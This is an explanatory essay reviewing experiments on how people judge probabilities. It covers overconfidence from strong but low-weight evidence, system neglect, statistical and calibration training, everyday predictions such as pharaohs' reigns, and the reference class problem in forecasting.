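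Strength and weight are harder to separate outside statistics, but Tversky argued that the distinction still helps. For example, a letter of recommendation can be very warm (high strength) but come from a writer with little credibility (low weight). In one study, people played a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each of two players decides whether to cooperate or exploit the other. They predicted their own choices and those of someone they had met only briefly. They had a vivid but thin impression of the other person and were significantly overconfident in predicting that person's choices. They knew themselves well and were slightly underconfident in predicting their own.

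This is better evidence of transfer than the coin problems, since predicting a stranger's choices has little in common with counting heads. But the explanation is less precise here, because nobody can measure the weight of a first impression the way they can count flips. If the explanation holds, people are likely to be overconfident about unprecedented questions. For example, an impressive demonstration of a new machine is strong evidence, but it has little weight when there are no similar machines to compare it with.

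### When the process itself may change

The bags and coins in these experiments stay the same throughout. Massey and Wu tested what people do when the source of the evidence may change. The computer started by drawing balls from a mostly red urn, but before each draw there was a small, stated chance that it would switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. The 40 participants in the first study, recruited at the University of Chicago, had taken a median of three university courses in mathematics or statistics.

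How much a blue ball means depends on the two urns and on how often switches happen. Suppose the urns are 60–40 and 40–60, the chance of a switch is 2%, and the first ball is blue. The two ways this could happen are:

- a switch and then a blue ball: 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012
- no switch and then a blue ball: 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392

The chance that a switch has happened is 0.012/(0.012 + 0.392), or about 3%. If the urns are instead 90–10 and 10–90, and the chance of a switch is 10%, both products are 0.09, so the same blue ball means a 50% chance that a switch has happened.

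Participants adjusted to such differences, but too little. Massey and Wu called this system neglect, meaning that people react mainly to the signal in front of them and only secondarily to the system that produced it. Someone who answered 20% in both cases would be overreacting in the first and underreacting in the second. Across their three experiments, overreaction was most common when the process was stable and the signals were noisy, and underreaction when the process was unstable and the signals were precise.

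Massey and Wu gave two business examples but warned against reading too much into them. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers investing in an X-ray-based manufacturing method, took this for a fundamental shift in the industry and moved significant resources into the method, but the shift did not come. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, a mistake that contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. These examples cannot establish system neglect, because nobody told Xerox or Schwinn how often their industries change. Participants in Massey and Wu's experiments knew the exact chance of a switch and still gave it too little weight. Forecasters who have to guess that chance have even less to draw their attention to it, and Massey and Wu remarked that in many situations it may be unknowable.

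### Weak and strong evidence in markets

Augenblick and colleagues tested how people judge weak evidence, which earlier experiments had left out. In March 2021 they recruited participants online and analysed the answers of the 500 who passed an attention check. A computer picked one of two decks at random. In the simplest version, one deck had a certain share of diamonds and the other had the same share of spades. Participants saw one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. If the green deck is 55% diamonds and the card is a diamond, the correct answer for green is 55%. Across the questions, the correct answer for the more likely deck ranged from 50.5% to about 95%.

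To describe the results, the researchers measured the strength of a card as the natural logarithm of the odds it implies. On average, people behaved as if a card of strength S had a strength of

0.88 × S^0.76

The table converts this formula back into probabilities.

| Correct answer | Answer implied by the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

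People overreacted to cards worth less than 64% and underreacted to cards worth more. The errors at the top of the table look tiny, but the person who answers 51.1% is treating the card as more than twice as strong as it is. If twenty such cards in a row pointed to the green deck, the correct probability would be 60%, and someone who made the same error with each card would reach 71%. (When participants saw three cards at once, they gave them less weight than a single card carrying the same total evidence, much as Griffin and Tversky would predict.)

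The participants also spent money badly. They could buy up to three cards, at rising prices. Most bought at least one from decks with a 55–45 split, where no card was worth its price, and 81% bought fewer than three from decks with a 73–27 split, where all three were worth buying.

A general preference for cautious answers cannot account for all of this. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) found that people who are unsure of the best answer drift towards an intermediate one when they choose between gambles, form beliefs or forecast economic variables. A drift towards 50% would explain why people say 83% instead of 90%, but it would also make them say less than 55% when the answer is 55%, and participants said more. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people's estimates of the strength of the evidence drift instead, so that someone with only a rough sense of a card's strength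 guesses that it is about as informative as evidence usually is.

Small rewards and an unfamiliar game might have produced these errors, so the researchers looked for them among people betting real money. Nobody knows the correct probability of a football result halfway through a match, so they tested whether people changed their minds only as much as they learned, as someone reasoning correctly should. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). If people reason correctly, their average movement equals the average fall in their uncertainty, whatever the event. Someone who goes from 20% to 40% and back to 20% has a movement of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 but is no less uncertain than before. A single swing like this is consistent with correct reasoning, but a forecaster who makes them regularly is overreacting.

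The sports data covered more than 5 million transactions on over 20,000 events in five major sports. The financial data were over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These prices can be used to work out the probabilities that traders give to the index's future levels. News is usually weak evidence about an outcome months away and strong evidence about one due tomorrow, so the researchers used the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence.

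In both markets, probabilities moved too much early on and too little near the end. In the options market, the switch happened about two weeks before expiry. This matches the card experiment, but the market evidence is less direct because prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, and the time remaining is only a rough guide to how informative each piece of news is.

Students judging coloured decks and professionals with money at stake show the same pattern, which is the best evidence here that an error on chance devices carries over to other questions. Sports results and share prices are still familiar events that resolve within months, so applying the finding to an unprecedented technology requires a further assumption. If that assumption holds, forecasts of distant events should change too much with each week's news, since almost any single result is weak evidence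 about what will exist in ten years.

### Described problems and learned ones

Psychologists have disagreed about how well people judge probabilities. In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that people's judgements were close enough to probability theory for psychologists to base their models on it. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman argued that people rely on a few mental shortcuts, which sometimes work well and sometimes lead to serious errors. By August 2020, one database listed 15,159 citations of the 1974 article and 497 of the 1967 review.

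Lejarraga and Hertwig argue in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (2021) that the experiments had changed more than the evidence about people. Edwards had trained in perception research, where participants respond to long series of lights or sounds, and he ran his probability experiments in a similar way, with people watching chips come out of a bag one after another and revising their answers as they went. After 1974, researchers usually gave participants a written description of a problem and asked for a single answer. Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments on four topics, including Bayesian reasoning and the probability of combined events, and found that described problems dominated the later research. They conclude that people did badly in experiments from which psychologists had largely removed the opportunity to learn.

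The study analyses methods, so it cannot show by itself how much better people would do with experience. The older research also found conservatism. Edwards summarised that people's answers differ in the proper directions, "though they are not always the proper amounts". Augenblick and colleagues have mixed evidence on whether experience helps. They used described card problems, and participants overreacted less and less to weak cards over twelve rounds of practice. But traders in betting and options markets have plenty of experience, and market prices show the same errors.

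If Lejarraga and Hertwig are right that people judge probabilities well after watching a process for long enough, weather forecasters and card players should benefit. This would be little help with an unprecedented question, where a forecaster has only a description of the problem, much like the participants who did badly. Formal teaching in statistics might make up for some of the missing experience, if people can apply what they learn to new kinds of problem.

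### Betting on chance and betting on judgement

People may treat two events differently even when the events seem equally likely. Tversky suggested that a person who puts the chance of rain at 30% means that rain is as likely as drawing a red ball from a box of 30 red and 70 green balls. If so, that person should be equally happy to bet on rain or on drawing a red ball. The standard method in decision theory for inferring people's probabilities from the bets they prefer relies on the same assumption.

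Daniel Ellsberg challenged the assumption that people's choices reveal their probabilities in 1961. In his example, one box contains 50 red and 50 green balls, and another contains red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red from the first box than on red from the second, and they also prefer the first box when betting on green. If these choices revealed their probabilities, they would have to think that red and green each have less than a 50% chance in the second box. Those chances would add up to less than 100%, although every ball is red or green.

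Some philosophers and economists defend these choices. Someone with an imprecise credence might give red in the second box a range of probabilities, from 0 to 100%, and judge each bet by the worst probability in its range. On this view, people avoid the second box because its probabilities are vague.

Chip Heath and Tversky found that vagueness cannot be the whole explanation. Tversky reports that people in their experiments chose between betting on their own judgement and betting on a chance event that was equally likely by their own estimate. They preferred to bet on their judgement in subjects they felt they knew well, but preferred the chance event in subjects they knew less about. Heath and Tversky called this the competence hypothesis. An expert's 70% is vaguer than a 70% lottery, so experts who judged by the worst figure in the range would have chosen the lottery, but they bet on their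 own judgement.

People's bets therefore reflect both how likely they think an event is and how competent they feel to judge it. Two people who both give a new technology a 30% chance may act very differently if one has spent years in the field and the other has only read about it. The specialist's greater willingness to bet would not show that their 30% is more accurate, since Heath and Tversky measured how knowledgeable people felt.

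## Experiments on carrying statistical training to new problems

People who would not judge a coin by three flips often judge a restaurant by one meal, though both are small samples. In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Nisbett and several colleagues studied when people notice this similarity, and whether teaching them about samples helps them notice it more often.

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, argued that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see the possible outcomes and how the sample arose, when chance plays an obvious part, and when their culture treats statistics as the normal way to think about such events, as it does with gambling and sport. A die meets all three conditions, but a stranger's helpfulness meets none, since it is hard even to say whether another trial would be the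 same person in a new situation or a new person in the same situation.

Children have to learn to reason statistically even about chance devices. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder used a magnet to stop a spinner on the same colour again and again. Children under about seven saw nothing odd in this and readily offered causes, such as "the pointer got tired". Older children understood that the overall results of many spins are predictable even though each spin is not. Nisbett and colleagues speculated that people later extend this understanding by analogy to other events that vary.

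### Making chance visible

In one experiment, 157 students read about David, who was choosing between a small college and an Ivy League university. His friends at the college liked it, while his friends at the university had many complaints. David then spent a day at each and formed the opposite impression. Among students who read this version of the story, 74% recommended the university, which meant trusting David's one-day visits over his friends' much longer experience.

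The other students read the same story, except that David had listed the classes and places he might visit and chosen among them by blindly dropping a pencil on the list. Only 56% of these students recommended the university. The share who gave a statistical reason, such as the brevity of the visit, was 56%, compared with 35% among students who read the original story.

The pencil made David's impressions better evidence, because a random selection of classes is more representative than the classes he happened to come across. Most students who saw both versions recognised this. But students who saw only the version with the pencil trusted his impressions less, apparently because the pencil made his visit look like a draw from an urn.

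Familiarity with a subject seems to have a similar effect. Another problem describes a football coach who finds that the most brilliant players at tryouts usually turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest. The statistical explanation is that they played unusually well that day. Among students who had played team sports, 56% chose this explanation, compared with 35% of the others. In a matching problem about auditions for a play, 59% of students with acting experience chose the statistical explanation, compared with 29% of those without. The football difference could be due to chance. Nisbett and colleagues also noted that experienced students may simply have recognised a standard answer in their field.

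People find statistical reasoning harder when a problem depends on personal judgement. In a study described by Nisbett and colleagues, one problem was whether baseball's seven-game World Series or football's single-game Super Bowl is the better way to find a champion, and another was whether a student should choose a course by its evaluations or by how enjoyable the first class was. For problems about measurable things like sporting ability, 41% of answers were statistical, compared with 12% for problems about matters like taste. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since a student's own reaction to a class can be a better guide to that student's taste than strangers' opinions. Nisbett and colleagues thought statistical answers were fully appropriate in both cases, but conceded that others with statistical training might disagree.

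How far people generalise from a sample also depends on what they already believe. In a further experiment, 46 students imagined exploring an island and finding unknown things there. After hearing that one sample of a rare element conducted electricity, they most often guessed that 100% of samples would. They generalised less from 20 blue birds of a new species, or from 20 obese men of one tribe. This is sensible, because the students already knew that samples of an element are nearly all alike in such properties, while people's weights vary more.

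### Teaching the law of large numbers

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether a short lesson with an urn would change how people think about everyday life. They randomly assigned 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey, in small groups, to one of five conditions. People in the first condition had no training, and those in the second read only a one-sentence definition of the law of large numbers and a brief example. Those in the third had an urn lesson, in which they read four pages about sampling and then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from a glass urn that was 70% blue and 30% red. Samples of 25 came closer to the true mix than samples of four or one. Those in the fourth studied three worked examples instead, and those in the fifth had both the urn lesson and the examples.

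Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems, and the law applied to 15 of them. Five of the 15 involved an obvious chance device. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that someone who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. Another five were about measurable things, such as the reliability of cars, and the last five were about personal judgements, such as which college someone would like.

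The table shows how many answers used a statistical idea such as chance or sample size, and how many of those used it well.

| Training | Statistical answers | Share of these that used the idea well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| Definition only | 44% | 58% |
| Urn lesson | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Urn lesson and examples | 64% | 71% |

The definition made no reliable difference, so the trained groups were probably not just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Across all groups, people gave statistical answers to 75% of the problems with chance devices, 48% of those about measurable things and 33% of those about personal judgements. Training raised all three by about the same amount. The worked examples were all about measurable things, yet they helped just as much with the other two types.

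A second experiment, with 166 Michigan undergraduates, varied the subject of the examples. Every trained group had the urn lesson, followed by examples of a single type. Untrained students gave statistical answers 53% of the time, compared with 72% for students whose examples involved chance devices, 81% for those with examples about measurable things and 79% for those with examples about personal judgement. The group trained on chance devices did worse than the other two even on problems about chance devices. Lessons about urns and slot machines did carry over to other problems, but students learned more when the examples were about other subjects.

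A test of transfer should also check whether people avoid a rule where it doesn't apply. In one problem, a brewery tests 300 cases of new bottles just after mechanics have tuned the filling machine. The sample is large enough, but it is biased because the machine is running unusually well. About 10% of people in the first experiment wrongly objected to the sample's size, whether or not they had training. Fong and colleagues checked six other problems for the same mistake. Almost nobody made it on three of them, and on the other three about 16% of trained people and 10% of untrained people made it. The training caused a little overuse of the rule and a much larger increase in its proper use.

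Fong and colleagues acknowledged limits to these results. People took the test immediately after the lesson, when the rule was fresh in their minds. The researchers also deliberately chose problems that some untrained people already answer statistically, so a short lesson may not help with problems in which hardly anyone thinks to look for a sample.

### What people remember outside the laboratory

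Answers to a problem about restaurants suggest that longer training has larger effects. In the problem, a businesswoman often goes back to restaurants where her first meal was excellent, and is usually disappointed. Only 5% of students who had never taken a college statistics course suggested that she might have been lucky the first time, compared with 80% of technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had PhDs. In another version, a businessman in Japan chooses his meals by dropping a pencil on a menu he can't read. Half of the untrained students gave a statistical answer to this version, but only about 10% of those answers explained the point well, compared with nearly 80% of the laboratory staff's answers. Making chance visible only reminded people of what they already knew. The laboratory staff probably differed from the students in ability as well as training, so the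 comparison exaggerates what courses can do.

Fong and colleagues avoided that problem by telephoning 193 men taking the same introductory statistics course. The callers presented the interview as a survey of opinions about sport. They interviewed a random half of the men in the first week of term and the rest in the last week. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that a player needs an exceptional year to win the award, and exceptional years seldom come twice in a row. The share of men who gave such an answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a question about batting averages, the share of statistical answers rose from 50% to 70%, but the course had no effect on answers to two other questions. Students therefore carried some of what they had learned into a casual conversation.

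In a 1991 study, Fong and Nisbett taught students the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them on problems from both subjects, either immediately or two weeks later. On the immediate test, it made no difference which subject the examples had come from. After two weeks, students did better on the subject they had trained on than on the other, but even on the other they did better than students with no training.

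Ploger and Wilson (1991), in a published comment on that study titled *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was statistically significant but pointed out that most college students did not apply their training to the problems. This matters for forecasting because nobody reminds a forecaster that a question calls for statistics.

The subject people study for years also affects their statistical reasoning. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning about everyday events, while training in chemistry did not. Psychologists and doctors work with people, who vary, whereas chemists can often rely on one pure sample behaving like the next.

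### Training people to be calibrated

Calibration training is meant to teach people how much to trust their own judgement, which they can't learn just from knowing that small samples are unreliable. People answer general-knowledge questions, state how confident they are in each answer, and then see how often they were right. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who is right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and who might therefore start saying 65%. Foster and Hart proposed the same correction for miscalibrated forecasts, but in calibration training people make it themselves.

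*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the classic experiments. In the first, people completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training was also tested on related tasks that involved assigning probabilities, and it helped modestly with several of them but not at all with two others.

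People who learn nearly everything from one round of feedback may have found a simple correction, such as lowering all their high probabilities. This would improve their judgements on tasks where they are overconfident but worsen them where they are underconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found evidence of this in a commercial course by Hubbard Decision Research, which takes three to four hours and uses questions on many subjects. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the course with questions about the populations of large cities.

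In one task, the analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They were very overconfident. Only about 56% of their ranges contained the right figure, averaged over the two tests, though they did much better after the course. In the other task, they said whether a statement comparing two cities was true and how sure they were. They were already underconfident on this task, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered the analysts' confidence without making them better at judging when they were right. The study had no control group, but it seems unlikely that the passage of a week or two alone produced this pattern.

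An earlier analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts found that intelligence analysts were underconfident, so a course that lowers their confidence further could make their forecasts worse.

One technique in the course compares a judgement with a chance device. An analyst who is 80% sure of an answer imagines two bets that could win $1,000. One pays if the answer is right, and the other pays if the analyst wins on a wheel with an 80% chance of winning. An analyst who prefers the wheel should lower the 80%, and one who prefers to bet on the answer should raise it, until the two bets seem equally attractive. But Heath and Tversky's betting experiments suggest a weakness in this method. If people like to bet on subjects they feel they know well, an expert may prefer to bet on the answer for that reason and raise a number that was already high enough.

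Simpler training may have no effect. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities was larger. Some learned after each answer whether they were right. Others also received a score that reflected their confidence, and learned after each block of questions whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither group's calibration improved, even though the type of question never changed. Training with an experienced instructor may do better, but this study gives reason to doubt that practice with automatic feedback is enough.

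### From trivia to real forecasts

Training firms claim more than these experiments support. According to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, Hubbard Decision Research has trained over 1,000 people since 2001, and its founder, Doug Hubbard, reports that 80% of them become perfectly calibrated on trivia within a few hours. He also claims the training predicts later success in real forecasting. That claim rests on the firm's own data and at least one trial with a control group but no random assignment. People who sign up for such a course, or whose employers pay for it, may forecast better than others for reasons unrelated to the training.

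*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) tested whether training improves forecasts of events that had not yet happened. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than half an hour, and it modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. The researchers call their study exploratory. They compared students with similar characteristics, but those students may still have differed in ways the matching missed.

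The best evidence that training improves real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a training module of less than an hour, which taught them to start from base rates, revise their forecasts according to the strength of new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

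*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% lower (better) than the control group's, and that the benefit appeared in all four years. If the control group scored 0.20, the trained group would score between about 0.18 and 0.19. This is a useful gain for an hour's work, but the overconfident forecaster Clara would lower her score by 20% if she corrected only her calibration.

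Nobody knew the answers when the volunteers made these forecasts, and because they were randomly assigned, the training probably caused the improvement. However, the comparison covers only people who forecast more than 30 questions in a year, so it could be misleading if training affected who kept going. The module also taught several things at once, and Chang and colleagues could not say which helped most. The experiment is good evidence that teaching a set of forecasting methods, including the use of base rates, improves forecasts, but it does not show that practising calibration on trivia would have the same effect.

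### Questions without a sample

In the experiments on the law of large numbers, the researchers decided which problems the rule applied to and wrote a sample into each, so people only had to recognise the sample. A question about a machine that nobody has built contains no sample until the forecaster chooses one, and none of these experiments tested how well people choose. The tournament questions were harder, but they concerned familiar kinds of events, such as missile tests, and had clear answers within months.

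Calibration is also more difficult when outcomes are slow to arrive. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should, given their own beliefs, always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, forecasters who regard the events as exchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard them as independent.

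Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and a forecaster has to predict 1,000 flips in advance. The right forecast for each flip is 50%. But every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so there is only about a 10% chance that the share of heads will fall between 45% and 55%. The forecaster will probably look badly calibrated without having made a mistake. If the forecaster instead saw each flip before predicting the next, forecasts made with the rule of succession would soon be close to the coin's true bias.

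Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". That seems too strong for weather or sport, where results arrive quickly. The objection is more serious for distant technologies, because many forecasts can depend on one unknown. If ten inventions all require the same breakthrough and would certainly follow from it, a forecaster who gives the breakthrough a 30% chance should give each invention 30% too. Either all ten will appear or none will, and the forecaster will look miscalibrated either way.

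## Experiments on borrowed base rates and analogies

Without a ready-made sample, someone predicting how long a stranger will live or how much a film will earn has to remember the base rate. If the subject is unfamiliar, they have to borrow one from something that seems similar. People are fairly good at remembering base rates but much less reliable at borrowing them.

### Predicting from a single number

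Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, to predict how long something would last or how large it would grow. Each student answered five questions, each based on a single number. For example, a student might be told that a film had taken $10 million so far and asked to predict its total takings, or told that a friend's favourite line of poetry was line 5 of a poem and asked to predict the poem's length. The number varied between students, so some predicted the life span of a man aged 18 and others that of a man aged 39, 61, 83 or 96. The researchers asked for intuitions, not complicated calculations.

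The researchers compared the median answers with the best possible predictions, calculated from records of 5,302 films, 1,000 poems, 2,150 members of the House of Representatives and other cases. For each prediction, they started with a prior, the share of real cases with each possible total. They ruled out totals smaller than the number the student had seen, and adjusted the probabilities of the rest on the assumption that one comes across a film or a life at a random moment. The prediction was the median of the resulting distribution. Gott's rule uses the same assumption, but with one prior for everything.

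The best way to turn the observed number into a prediction depends on the shape of the prior.

| Shape of the prior | Examples | Best guess of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve: most cases are near the average | Life spans, film running times | Near the average at first, then slightly above the observed number |
| Power law: many small cases and a few enormous ones | Film earnings, poem lengths | The observed number times a constant |
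| Erlang distribution: an early peak and a long tail | Representatives' time in office, pharaohs' reigns | The observed number plus a constant |

For films the constant is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should end up with about $60 million. The same rule would be absurd for life spans, because it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112.

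Students switched between these patterns without being told to. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish the students' median answers from the best predictions for life spans, film earnings, running times, poems and representatives' terms. The students also came close on baking times for cakes, which follow no simple curve. The researchers dropped a question about marriages because 52% of the answers were "forever". People can apparently use a base rate well when they have absorbed it from experience, even though they revise too little when an experimenter tells them about bags of poker chips.

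### The pharaohs

Few students have any experience of ancient Egypt. In one question, they had to imagine a history book showing that a pharaoh had been ruling for 11 years, and predict how long the whole reign lasted. The best guess follows from the Erlang distribution.

- Before the student learns anything about this pharaoh, the probability of a reign of T years is proportional to T × e^(−T/b). The number b sets the scale: the larger it is, the longer reigns tend to be.
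- The probability of catching a reign of T years at one particular point is proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two expressions cancels the T and leaves e^(−T/b).
- The chance that the reign lasts at least x more years is therefore e^(−x/b). This equals 50% when x is b × ln 2, or about 0.69 × b.

The best guess for a pharaoh's total reign is the time already reigned plus b × ln 2, where b is about 9.34 in the records of 126 pharaohs. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the best guess is 11 + 6.5 = 17.5 years.

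The students' predictions were higher. To find out why, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned. The median answer was 30 years, whereas the true b implies about 16. A typical reign of 30 years corresponds to a b of 17.9. With that value, the formula gives 11 + 12.4 = 23.4 years, and its results closely matched the first group's predictions across all five versions of the question.

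| Years reigned so far | Best guess with the true b | Best guess with the believed b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 19.4 |
| 11 | 17.5 | 23.4 |
| 23 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

The students correctly added roughly the same number of years however long the pharaoh had already ruled, but they added about 12 when they should have added six and a half. Griffiths and Tenenbaum called the predictions "slightly too high", which is fair for the total length of the reign. But a forecaster only has to predict the years remaining, and the students' figure for those was nearly double the right one. Gott's rule, which doubles the time so far, comes closer to the right prediction than the believed b does in every row except the last.

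Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggested that the students had reasoned by analogy with modern monarchs. Monarchs of any period stop reigning for much the same reasons, such as death and succession, so the analogy gives the right shape for the distribution of reign lengths. But people died younger in ancient Egypt. The students may have known this and shortened their estimate of the typical reign, but not by enough. This explanation fits the errors, though the follow-up question tested only what the students believed about reigns, not where the belief came from.

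The error may also depend on who is answering. In the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky describes a later study by Rachel Stephens and colleagues. Australian and Chinese participants both judged pharaohs' reigns well but had more trouble with bus routes. Australians greatly overestimated the number of stops on Beijing's routes, while Chinese participants, who knew the system, underestimated it. Australians also underestimated the number of stops on routes in their own city.

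Stephens and colleagues think the difference depends on whether people can recall actual numbers. Most people have heard how long some monarch reigned and how long people live, but hardly anyone counts the stops on the way home. If this is right, years of experience with something do not guarantee a usable base rate for it. An engineer may have worked on dozens of projects without noting how many finished late.

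### Individuals and crowds

Each student in the original experiment made only one prediction about pharaohs, so the experiment showed a close fit only for the group's median. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a paper also titled *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked how little each person could know for the median to still fit. They simulated people who remember two examples of each kind of thing. Given a number, each simulated person predicts the smallest remembered example that is at least that large. If neither example is large enough, the person guesses 30% more than the number given.

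Suppose someone hears that a favourite line is line 5 of a poem, and remembers poems of 4 and 14 lines. The poem can't have only 4 lines, so they guess 14. In six of the eight subjects, the median predictions of a simulated crowd using this crude method fitted the students' answers better than the full calculation did. One exception was life spans, where the simulated people predicted that a 96-year-old would live to almost 125. Reducing the final guess from 30% above the current age to 3% above it fixed this.

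To tell the two accounts apart, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, ran an experiment in which later questions depended on a participant's earlier answers. For instance, a participant who predicted a life span of 80 would later see a random age between 0 and 80. If people reason as Griffiths and Tenenbaum proposed, the answers will eventually follow the participant's own prior, whatever number the series started with.

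A person with only two memories, say of deaths at 70 and 89, would behave very differently. Sooner or later this person would answer 70. Every later question would then concern an age of 70 or less, so every later answer would also be 70. Real participants did not do this, and Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that individuals know a good deal about how everyday quantities are distributed.

Their experiment is strong evidence that people don't rely on two fixed memories. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that they recall a couple of fresh examples each time, because their answers would then also spread out over many questions. Lewandowsky and colleagues reasonably objected that someone with so many examples to draw on no longer has sparse knowledge.

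The dispute affects how much forecasters gain from asking several people. Combining answers fills in gaps if each person remembers different examples, but it cannot remove an error they all share. The median for the pharaohs was too high even with 191 answers, presumably because most of the students had borrowed from the same source.

Marcus and Davis (2013) objected to the word "optimal" because the calculations assume people come across things at a random moment, which is false for some of the questions. Favourite lines of poetry are usually the first or last line of a poem. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days and $533 million in all, so nobody heard a running total of $10 million. Most films showing at any given time have already earned most of what they will earn. The best predictions for films should therefore be lower than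 Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated, and students who matched the calculation were overestimating.

Marcus and Davis also complained that researchers pick tasks on which people do well. People are good at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, but many misjudge which way a loaded balance beam will tip. Both tasks depend on weight, distance and leverage, so skill at one problem does not always carry over to another governed by the same principles. The experiment on everyday predictions still shows that people know the rough shape of many familiar distributions, but not that they use this knowledge perfectly.

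### When the likeness is irrelevant

The analogy between pharaohs and modern monarchs was at least relevant, because the two have similar jobs. Irrelevant similarities also influence people's judgements. In *Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In a third experiment, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an imaginary international crisis. Their advice changed depending on which historical episode the crisis resembled, even though the similarities were irrelevant.

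The samples are small, and none of the judgements had a correct answer to check against. But an irrelevant detail should not change a recommendation at all, so the direction of the error is clear even without a correct answer. The coaches and sportswriters judged players for a living, and irrelevant details still influenced them.

Politicians seem to choose analogies in a similar way. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reviews historical research on foreign policy, including a 1973 study by Ernest May. May found that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. President Lyndon Johnson, for example, cited the 1938 Munich Agreement with Hitler as a reason not to compromise in Vietnam.

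Blair and colleagues then tested how such comparisons affect an audience. In three experiments with 4,444 Americans, when a president justified a policy with a historical analogy, the public's belief that the president had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications worked about as well. The gain comes from offering a precedent, though members of the public may have no way of knowing whether it is a good one.

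### One case, several base rates

Even after rejecting irrelevant similarities, a forecaster may still have several base rates to choose from, because one case can belong to several relevant classes. Suppose an energy company plans to build a tidal power station of a completely new design, and an investor wants to know the chance that it will open on time. The investor finds these (invented) records.

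| Reference class | Past cases | Opened on time | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations built by this company | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Power stations built at sea | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Power stations of a completely new design | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| New designs built at sea by this company | 0 | 0 | none |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. All three base rates are correct, and the new station belongs to all three classes. The narrowest class, which takes every feature into account, is empty, so Laplace's rule of succession would give the station a 50% chance that comes entirely from the prior. Averaging the three base rates gives 43%, but nothing in the records justifies weighting them equally. The right figure could even fall outside the range of 10% to 80%, since a careful company might do worse than anyone when it tries a new design at sea.

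The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this is a problem for every major interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can simply pick a number, but must still choose a base rate if the number is supposed to reflect the evidence. Hájek thinks the basic kind of probability is relative to a description, so the station has an 80% chance as one of the company's projects and a 10% chance as a new design. The two figures no longer contradict each other, but the investor still has to choose which one to bet on.

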